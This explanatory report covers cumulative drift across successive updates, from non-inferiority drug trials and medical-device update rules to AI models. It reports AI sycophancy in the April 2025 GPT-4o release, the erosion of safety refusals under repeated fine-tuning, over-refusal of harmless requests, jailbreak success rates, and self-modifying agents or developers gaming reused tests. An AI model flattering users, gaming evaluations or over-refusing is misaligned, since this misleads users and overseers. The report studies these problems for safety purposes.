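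A drug that passes can become the usual treatment, and the next trial may compare a new drug with it. If each drug is slightly worse than the last, patients can end up with a much worse treatment even though every trial succeeded. Researchers call this bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. The risk is greater when patients do not keep to their assigned treatment. If 10% switch to the other group's treatment, the groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns that bio-creep can also affect heart valves and coronary stents (small tubes that hold arteries open) when manufacturers test each generation only against the one before.

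Non-inferiority trials also lack an internal check, as Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass*. A new drug may pass because the trial was too insensitive to detect a difference, whereas the same flaw in an ordinary trial would make the drug fail.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, estimated how well the margins in 174 trials protected against worse treatments. For each trial, they simulated the chance that a treatment that passed was really worse than the standard, and the median was 56%. They assumed that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse, and the trials reduced that share only to an average of 52%. If half of the treatments were worse to begin with, the trials would reduce the share to 36%. These figures measure how weakly the trials filter out worse treatments,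 but they do not show that treatments actually declined over time, and many of the losses could be tiny.

One remedy is to keep a fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing each margin partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the comparison drug.

### When is an update acceptable?

Bio-creep could happen faster in software, because a company can propose a new version every month. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines how a regulator could let a company update a diagnostic model automatically under rules agreed in advance, as in the FDA's change control plans.

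Their rule has to handle several measures at once. A diagnostic model has a sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly identifies, and a specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update from version f to version f′ is acceptable if

m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure, and m(f′) > m(f) on at least one

where m is the score on a measure and ε is the margin, which can differ between measures. In other words, no measure may fall by more than the margin, and at least one must improve. The margin allows a developer to give up a little specificity for a gain in sensitivity, or to leave a nearly perfect measure alone while improving another.

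Nobody knows a model's true scores, so an update passes only if the data give enough evidence that it is acceptable. Each test has an error rate, α, which caps the chance of approving an unacceptable update. If a company proposes 20 unacceptable updates and tests each at α = 5%, one may pass by chance.

Acceptability is not transitive, so much depends on which earlier version the test uses. Feng and colleagues compared four policies that test updates.

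| Policy | What each update is compared with | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last version | The most recently approved version | 5% for each test |
| First version | The original version | 5% for each test |
| All versions, count limit | Every approved version | At most 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 time points |
| All versions, ratio limit | Every approved version | A limit of 0.2 on expected bad approvals relative to proven improvements |

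They also simulated two extremes, approving everything and never updating at all.

Under the last two policies, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. So, barring errors, no measure can fall more than ε below the best level it has reached in an approved version. This cumulative limit rises as the system improves. The last-version policy has no such limit.

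Feng and colleagues compare each update with every earlier version in turn, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. Because an update must pass every comparison, the whole series of comparisons can share one error rate instead of needing a separate error allowance for each.

### How the error allowance is spent and regained

The count limit works like a bank account. The company chooses an error rate for each update it proposes, and the rates in the current window must not add up to more than the total allowance:

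α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ ≤ α

With an allowance of 0.2, the company could test four updates at 0.05 each. It would then have to wait until the first test left the window and freed its 0.05. It could instead test 20 updates at 0.01 each, but each would need stronger evidence to pass. An infinitely long window would give a permanent guarantee, but the company would never regain any allowance, so approvals would become increasingly difficult, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

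Under the ratio limit, the company can also earn allowance by proving that its model has improved. An approved version becomes a benchmark if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on any. If the current window contains B new benchmarks, the rule is

(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ) / (1 + B) ≤ α

Two new benchmarks would therefore raise the allowance from 0.2 to 0.6. Ordinary approvals do not raise it, because a company could then increase its allowance by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other. Each new benchmark needs to be compared only with the previous one, because being better in this strict sense is transitive. A second limit of the same form controls how often a version becomes a benchmark by mistake.

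### A series of small trade-offs

Feng and colleagues designed their first simulation to cause bio-creep. The margin is 0.05 for both measures. Each proposal loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that worsens alternates from one proposal to the next. The table shows the results if every proposal is adopted and the scores contain no sampling error.

| Update | Sensitivity, change from original | Specificity, change from original | Compared with predecessor | Compared with original |
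|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025 | +0.0125 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | −0.0375 | 0 | Passes | Fails |
| 4 | −0.025 | −0.025 | Passes | Fails |
| 20 | −0.125 | −0.125 | Passes | Fails |

Every update passes when compared with its predecessor, because one measure falls by only half the margin and the other improves. After two updates, however, both measures are 0.0125 below the original, and after twenty they are 0.125 below. Also testing each update against the original would stop the second one, because neither measure would be better than the original. If that test applied only the margin, it would not stop the series until the seventh update, when sensitivity would be 0.0625 below the original.

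The simulated results, averaged over 50 runs of 200 time points, were similar. Under the last-version policy, about nine updates passed, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%. Many more updates would have passed if approval had not required statistical evidence, so the testing slowed the decline but did not stop it. Under each of the other three policies, about one update passed on average, and both measures ended within about one percentage point of where they began.

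### Why the first version can be a poor reference

In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternately worsened and improved in stretches of ten. Of the four testing policies, comparison with the first version gave the worst results, with a final sensitivity of 74.9% versus about 80% under the other three.

The original model had a sensitivity of about 70%. Once the approved version had reached 80%, a proposal at 73% was clearly worse than the current version but could still beat the original. A fixed reference stops a system from falling far below its starting point, but it lets a much improved system lose most of its gains. Medical device manufacturers have similar freedom when they match an old predicate instead of the best current product.

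Comparing each proposal with the last version did slightly better here than the two stricter policies. This rolling comparison rejects a proposal that is worse than its predecessor on both measures, so it handles straightforward declines well, but it is weak against a series of trade-offs.

The table gives sensitivity in the first four simulations. The results for specificity were mostly similar.

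| Policy | Trade-offs, final | Ups and downs, final | Growing data, average over time | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| All versions, count limit | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| All versions, ratio limit | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
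| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

### The cost in missed improvements

In the third simulation, the developer kept retraining the model on a growing set of data, so most proposed updates were good. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but the stricter ones took longer to get there. Their average sensitivity over the whole run was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the last-version policy, which means 15 more missed cases for every 1,000 ill people. It was almost ten points lower than if the developer had adopted every update.

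In the fourth simulation, each proposal improved both measures by about four points. The stricter policies again averaged one to two points less than the policy of comparing with the last version, although all the updated models finished at about 80%. The ratio limit did slightly better than the count limit because the model improved fast enough to increase the allowance.

These drawbacks are modest compared with those of never updating, but patients bear them during the delay. Whether a strict test is worthwhile depends on the developer's proposals. If nearly all of them are good, the test mostly causes delay, but if they tend to trade one quality for another, it prevents a decline that would otherwise continue.

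### What the guarantee leaves out

The rule guards against deterioration only in the measures chosen for it. A model could get worse for one group of patients and still pass if its overall sensitivity stayed the same and the developer didn't measure that group separately.

The guarantee also covers only a window of time, not the system's whole life. An expected 0.2 bad approvals per window adds up to an expected two over ten windows. Feng and colleagues concluded that a fully automatic policy could not both control errors permanently and approve good updates quickly. They suggested that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between, which would amount to regular re-baselining.

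Finally, the mathematics depends on a fairly stable population. In a fifth simulation, conditions changed over time, so the better of two versions could later become the worse. The count-limit policy approved a bad update that had looked good when tested, and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, whereas leaving the original model alone gave 77.3%.

### Reusing the same test data

The policies described so far use newly collected data for every test. Collecting new data can be slow and expensive in medicine, so developers may want to reuse one test set. But they learn something about that set from each result, and they can end up with a model that performs better on it than on new patients.

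Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately sought approval for harmful changes. The first model was already ideal, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. The developer tried raising and lowering the model's weight on each variable unrelated to the outcome, and kept going in any direction that passed until a change failed. With a test set of 100 cases and an ordinary statistical test at an error rate of 10%, at least one worse model passed in 75% of runs. The results suggested that the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks ill people above healthy ones, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

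The remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed, which limits what the developer can learn about the test set, and to make the error allowance cover every path the developer might take. The developer may propose a different update after a pass than after a failure, so 15 rounds allow 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, possible tests. Dividing an allowance of 10% equally among them would leave about three in a million for each, and almost no updates would pass.

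A less wasteful method recycles the allowance by moving a passed update's share to later tests. More updates could pass if the calculation also accounted for how similar successive models are, or if the developer described a likely series of updates in advance. In a second simulation with mostly good proposals, about two updates passed under equal division, 4.5 with recycling, and 5 to 5.5 with the further refinements. The final AUC was 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with equal division. All the methods kept the chance of approving any worse model to 10%.

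These simulations also required each update to beat the original model, by a margin that rose by 0.01 with every approval. A developer could therefore keep the original as a fixed reference without giving up most of the gains made since.

### When the population changes

If hospitals start treating different patients, the original model may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. An updated model could then beat the original on today's patients and still be worse than the original was when the regulator approved it.

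*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) shows deterioration in two sets of real data. The average error score of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over about ten years. The average error of a model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars.

To address this, Feng let the approval policy adapt as well. The system runs several policies in parallel, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. If the population does not shift too much from one time point to the next, the average error cannot exceed that penalty by more than a chosen margin.

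In four simulations, a version that drew on 12 policies matched or beat the best single policy, and no single policy was best in all four. Repeated tests against a baseline worked well while the population was stable, but poorly when it shifted after each approval. In the intensive care data, approving every update gave the lowest error, 0.075, and the adaptive method's error was about 0.08.

This guarantee is weaker than those for a stable population. It limits the average error over time, so the error could be high for a month even if the average for the year is low. It also relies on having a safe alternative when the model declines to answer, and on learning the true outcome soon after each prediction.

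### AI agents that modify themselves

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar methods to AI agents that propose changes to their own instructions, tools and memory. An agent may propose dozens of changes in a day and check them all on the same few hundred problems. As *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes, the difficulty is that the system repeatedly selects changes to itself based on limited evidence.

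Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, proposed a strict solution. Each update must be better than the current version, not merely close to it, and a single error allowance has to last for the system's whole life. One way to divide an allowance δ is to give test number k

δ / [k(k + 1)]

These amounts never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted update is a true improvement on the chosen measure. Bio-creep can occur only if a test makes an error, because "better than" is transitive.

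A lifetime limit makes approvals steadily harder to obtain. With a lifetime allowance of 0.05, the first test gets 0.025 and the tenth only about 0.00045. In one set of calculations, an ordinary 5% test had a 29% chance of detecting a modest improvement, while the tenth test under the lifetime limit had a 5% chance. The developer could restart the allowance, but that would end the original lifetime guarantee.

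It is unclear how much the lifetime limit adds to careful testing of each update. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a quick check alone approved at least one non-improving update in 76.5% of runs. The lifetime limit let none through in 2,000 runs, but neither did an ordinary 5% test, which needed less data. In another experiment, the lifetime limit prevented more errors, but nearly all of them were approvals of updates that made no difference.

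*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines a lifetime allowance with a correction for how accepted changes can alter the conditions in which the agent is later tested. The statistical parts are well established, but Sengupta did not prove that the combination is safe when the agent itself proposes the changes and might exploit weaknesses in the tests.

The most recent method, from *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), again uses non-inferiority. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that perform worse by more than a set margin. Each accepted update increases the error allowance for later tests. The method also corrects for reused test questions, but the developer has to guess how large the correction should be.

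Researchers tested a statistical approval rule called TRUST on question-answering and programming tasks with two language models. Over 30 rounds, 46% of the updates accepted by a simple rule, which took any update with a higher test score, were not improvements, compared with 3% under TRUST. The final gains were closer, averaging 24.8 percentage points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simple rule. TRUST also missed many good updates. It accepted 11% to 21% of the true improvements, depending on the setting, while the simple rule accepted 38% to 60%. Two versions of the lifetime limit were far stricter than TRUST. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three in 900 rounds.

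TRUST compares each update only with its predecessor, so tolerated losses can add up. With the margin of 10 percentage points used in the experiments, an agent that starts at 80% could lose nine points in each of five updates and end at 35%, without any of the updates counting as an error. Gao and colleagues include these losses in their formula for the final gain, but they do not cap the total. In their experiments, the largest average fall from an earlier peak in any setting was only 0.27 points. With only 200 test questions, an update that lost nine points would seldom have produced enough evidence to pass. A larger test set would make such an update more likely to pass, because it would be easier to confirm that the loss was within the margin.

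## How much do AI models change through a series of small updates?

A short series of ordinary updates can change an AI model a great deal. In one experiment, a chat model's safety score fell by almost three-quarters over five rounds of training on harmless material. A careful reviewer could have noticed the damage from most of those rounds, so the experiment is weaker evidence about changes that look acceptable one by one. The best-documented commercial failure came from several changes combined in a single release. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows a model's safety through dozens of approved updates.

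### What can change between versions

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to make it helpful and safe (post-training). After release, they can do more post-training, or change the software around the model without changing the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes both kinds of change.

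| Change | What the developer alters | Effect on the name that users see |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, including new reward signals or data | The weights | Usually a new dated version, but a general name can move to it unchanged |
| Numerical compression | The precision of the weights | The name can stay the same |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | The name can stay the same |
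| Tools and retrieval | What the model can do or look up | The name can stay the same |
| Filters | Separate classifiers that screen requests or answers | The name can stay the same |
| Routing | Which model handles a request | The name can stay the same |

A dated name, or snapshot, is supposed to refer to one fixed model, while a general name, or alias, can point to different models over time. The alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases over 19 months. All nine AI companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Seven of the companies had a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which snapshot it was running.

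Even a model snapshot may not keep behaving the same way. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test that used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 to evaluate AI agents. The test showed a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 but none in eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but nobody has confirmed one, and a score of exactly zero in all eight June runs could also mean that something in the test had broken.

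### How a model inherits from earlier ones

If a developer continues training an existing model, the new version inherits the old model's weights and any faults in them. A model can also inherit traits through data, when developers train it on text that an earlier model wrote, even if the new model starts from fresh weights.

The training recipe, including its reward signals and examples, also carries over between releases. If a company starts every release from the same pre-trained model but reuses the previous recipe, damage to the weights cannot build up across releases, though the recipe can still drift as staff add to it. The company can undo a bad addition by leaving it out the next time it trains, which is much harder when later versions inherit weights that the addition has already changed.

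### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

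OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. To make such an update, staff often tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

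In an invented example of how that can happen, the primary signal has a weight of 10 and each of three new signals has a weight of 2. Adding any one of them leaves the primary signal with 83% of the total weight, but adding all three leaves it with 63%. Testing each new signal separately would not show how the system behaves with all three.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the model.

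By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its process so that problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality could block a release, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for users to give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had expected this update to be subtle and had not drawn attention to it beforehand.

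The episode is a good example of changes interacting, but not of gradual drift, because the trouble appeared in one release. OpenAI evaluated the changes together by testing the whole model, but the main weakness was that it didn't measure the quality that had gone wrong. Similarly, a cumulative limit doesn't protect a quantity that nobody tracks.

OpenAI also called this explanation an early assessment, and it did not report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. If the thumbs-up signal caused most of the sycophancy, this was closer to one harmful change than to a harmful combination.

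### A habit that grew over several versions

OpenAI's GPT-5 models provide better evidence of accumulation. They developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The habit then spread into broader training data, according to The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026).

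*ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit was still obvious in early tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote that one "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, but that over several generations the habit became hard to miss. There was no sudden drop in a test score that would have linked the habit to a particular change.

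This case closely resembles the heap of wheat. Restoring the previous version would have helped less than it did with GPT-4o, because the previous version had the habit too. But mentions of goblins are easy to count and do little harm, and the case shows only that a trait can grow unnoticed, not that dangerous traits usually do.

### Repeated fine-tuning and the loss of safety behaviour

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular task or subject. By 2024, researchers had shown that one round of fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. More recent experiments have tested several rounds in a row.

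In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, on medicine, law, computer code, finance and science, one after another. Most rounds used about 5,000 examples. After each round, they scored the model's safety out of 100, based on its refusals of harmful requests, its truthfulness and its lack of social bias. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their method, SafeAnchor, which steers training away from the directions in the weights that matter most for safety.

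| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Change from previous | SafeAnchor | Change from previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | – | 91.4 | – |
| Medicine | 78.3 | −13.1 | 89.8 | −1.6 |
| Law | 61.5 | −16.8 | 87.1 | −2.7 |
| Code | 43.6 | −17.9 | 85.2 | −1.9 |
| Finance | 32.7 | −10.9 | 83.4 | −1.8 |
| Science | 24.9 | −7.8 | 81.6 | −1.8 |

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the damage clearly accumulated, and no single subject caused it. When the researchers tried the first three subjects in all six orders, the final score was always between 40.5 and 44.9. But a reviewer who saw the score fall 13 points after the first round would probably have stopped there.

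The SafeAnchor results are a better example of cumulative drift, although Guo and colleagues present them as a success. Someone willing to accept a loss of up to three points per round would have approved every round, but the total loss was 9.8 points. A cumulative limit of five points would have stopped the third round.

SafeAnchor has a safeguard of this kind, which retrains the model on safety examples if its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests falls more than 5% below the original rate. This happened only three times in 15 rounds of the main experiment. The check covers only refusals, whereas the safety score also includes truthfulness and bias. Another part of the method builds a rolling comparison into training by penalising differences from the previous model rather than the original.

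Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a less regular pattern. They trained two other small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code, summaries of German news and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. They then gave each model 240 harmful requests. On average, the share that Mistral answered harmfully rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. The rate ended higher than it began in every order, but some rounds lowered it. In one sequence, Mistral's rate climbed from 52.1% to 72.9% over two rounds, then fell to 57.9% after the third.

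The effect of a round also depended on what came before it. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate by less than 5 percentage points, to 10.4%, when it came first, but by 13 or 22 points when it came last, depending on the order of the earlier rounds. A developer who tested this training only on the original model would therefore have badly underestimated its effect on a later version, and reviewers miss this kind of interaction when they rely on old evidence about a change.

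Some changes were for the better. The original Llama model refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious. After ordinary fine-tuning, it refused about 12%. Someone who measured only helpfulness would have seen a steady improvement.

Researchers only partly understand why training on harmless data can weaken a model's earlier safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the content is usually innocent, but that training on it changes the weights in ways that can overwrite the effects of safety training. Some examples do more damage than others, so filtering out the worst can help.

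### Training that preserves or restores safety

Developers can often prevent this loss, and sometimes produce a model that refuses more harmful requests than the original. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested two forms of replay, which mixes a small set of safety examples into each round. They added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 task examples. In one form, the model learned to copy suitable answers, including refusals, and in the other it learned to match the original model's probabilities for each next word. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

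| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Copying suitable answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

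Training the models to match the original, which served as a fixed reference, kept both close to their starting points, as expected, but also preserved their faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Copying suitable answers made Mistral much safer by one measure and much less useful by another. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both the harmful answers and the unnecessary refusals.

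These results suggest that repeated training does not inevitably erode safety. They also show that a repair can itself change a model substantially. A version of Mistral that refuses two-thirds of the harmless requests in a test behaves very differently from the model the developer started with.

### Traits that pass through generated data

A model can inherit a trait from another model through training data in which people cannot see that trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning. They gave one model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait, although the data never mentioned cats. In their experiments, this happened only if the two models shared a base model or behaved very similarly.

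Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended this to ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and asked it to continue 30,000 number sequences. After removing any output that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy produced numbers for the next one, and so on. They ran three chains and asked each model to choose animals.

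The first model mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation after it did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. The trait faded but persisted through ten complete replacements of the weights. After the first generation, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average, so comparing neighbouring models would have revealed little.

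Behavioural tests could also miss the trait. Each model had trained with a standard system prompt, and when Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. Measurements of their internal activity still showed a trace of the trait. To check that the trace could affect behaviour, they took the internal difference between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to untouched copies of the original. With no system prompt, those copies mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers.

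The three chains may not be typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the starting models because an unusually large share of their output survived the filter. In another chain, the first model wrote mostly words, so little data survived, and the trait died out.

It is also unclear how often this happens outside experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was neither very small nor very large, and training all the weights eliminated it. It could also weaken sharply without the system prompt used in training. In one test, a model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. However, Cloud and colleagues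 had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

### When do traits grow?

A trait that grows with each generation of a model is much more dangerous than one that fades. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They trained a model to show a trait, used its output to train the next model, and repeated this for up to 20 cycles.

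When each cycle restarted from the initial model and trained it only to imitate the previous cycle's output, traits mostly held steady or faded. In one set of 270 trials using free-form documents, traits grew in only 12. Growth often depended on incidental settings. Superstitious optimism increased with 24 starting examples but almost vanished by the sixth cycle with 26. Models whose traits grew also tended to become incoherent, and one ended up replying almost entirely in emojis.

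Roe and colleagues got different results when they kept training the same weights on preferences. In each cycle, they taught the model to prefer its latest answers to those of the initial model. Traits such as superstitious optimism grew over successive cycles, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often remained fairly coherent. When they restarted training from the initial model each cycle, the growth mostly disappeared.

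This difference arises because imitation copies a trait, usually with some loss, whereas this kind of preference training pushes the model further from its starting point every time. A company would be doing something similar if it kept updating one model with feedback from users who liked whatever the latest version did. Roe and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could grow in this way, although they did not test it under preference training. They also used small models and datasets, with only 12 questions for each trait. Their most practical finding for developers is that restarting from an earlier model can stop the growth.

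A trait can become serious without going through many cycles. Roe and colleagues also describe a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave well beyond the subject of those examples. This unexpectedly broad effect came from one harmful step, so it is not evidence of cumulative drift, but it does show that an update's subject is a poor guide to how much of the model will change. A review confined to that subject could miss most of the damage.

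### Commercial and open models over time

Comparisons of released models do not show a general decline in safety. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for prompts that would make Google's Gemma models produce harmful answers. The search succeeded in 19.0% of attempts with Gemma 2, 33.7% with Gemma 3 and 12.3% with Gemma 4. Gemma 4 was the safest overall, and attacks involving cybercrime almost stopped working on it, but those seeking misinformation still succeeded 52.8% of the time. Each model was tested in only three runs, so these differences are tentative.

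*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight models in two phases, using harmful prompts with and without images. Attacks became 8% more successful against GPT models and 10% more against Claude models, though Claude remained the safest family. Attacks became 7% less successful against Pixtral models and 5% less against Qwen models. The GPT models became more vulnerable to prompts with images but slightly less vulnerable to text-only prompts.

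Comparing only the oldest and newest versions can hide a temporary decline. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared how often AI-written code works with how often it is also secure. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between the two was smaller in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between. Comparing every version with the first would reveal the temporary widening.

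These studies compare major releases that may differ in many ways, so they reveal little about the effect of small updates. But they are useful evidence that drift doesn't have to make models more dangerous. Developers add safety training as well as capabilities, and in some families the later model is clearly better.

### The missing long chains

The experiments on repeated training cover far fewer rounds than a long history of approved updates would. Guo and colleagues stopped after five rounds and acknowledge that longer sequences need more rigorous study. The chain of owl-loving models reached ten generations. If the trend in its internal measurements continued, the hundredth generation would still have 45% of the first model's trace, but nobody has run the chain that far. The 20-cycle runs by Roe and colleagues restarted from the initial model each time. Nearly all of this work used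 models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

More importantly, these experiments did not test cumulative drift in the strict sense, because the researchers did not reject updates that failed a review, however much damage a round had done. The closest match is the 30-round test of the TRUST approval rule, but it measured task performance rather than safety.

To test cumulative drift directly, researchers would set a pass mark for each update, discard the failures and continue until 50 updates had passed. They would then compare the last model with the first, using safety tests that had played no part in the approvals. They would need to repeat the experiment several times, both with continuous training and with a restart from the original weights for each update. AI companies could do part of this now with versions they have already released, if they kept the old weights and records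 of what they changed.

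## Which changes to an AI model trigger a new safety assessment today?

A developer usually has to reassess an AI model when it becomes much more capable or much riskier. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether that has happened, and few of the rules call for adding small changes together. Two sets of rules also set regular deadlines. The AI company Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its public models every three to six months, and the European Union's code for the most powerful models calls for an update every six months if a leading model has changed. These deadlines are the current rules' best protection against cumulative drift, because they apply however small the individual changes are.

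### Anthropic's move from a formula to a calendar

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks since 2023. From October 2024 to February 2026, the policy contained a numerical trigger for a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic first ran quick tests to see whether a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. A model counted as notably more capable if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if it had accumulated six months of improvements made after the main training.

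Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. For example, using three times the computing power three times as efficiently gives nine times the effective compute.

The old trigger limited cumulative change from a fixed reference. Three updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would have multiplied it by about 4.1 in total, so the third would have triggered a comprehensive assessment. If each update had been compared only with the version before it, none would have triggered one. Anthropic counted later improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their combined effect.

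The interval between rounds of tests was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late because it was improving its methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the tests.

Anthropic dropped the formula when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. This covers all the company's public models and any internal models that the company believes pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The report has to estimate how much risk remains after safeguards, so a model cannot pass just because it resembles its predecessor.

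Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It does not define "significantly" numerically. Small updates can still add up under this test, but only until Anthropic publishes an analysis of one of the updated models. A system card, the document that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety, is enough. The next model is then compared with that one too, so earlier gains in effect no longer count.

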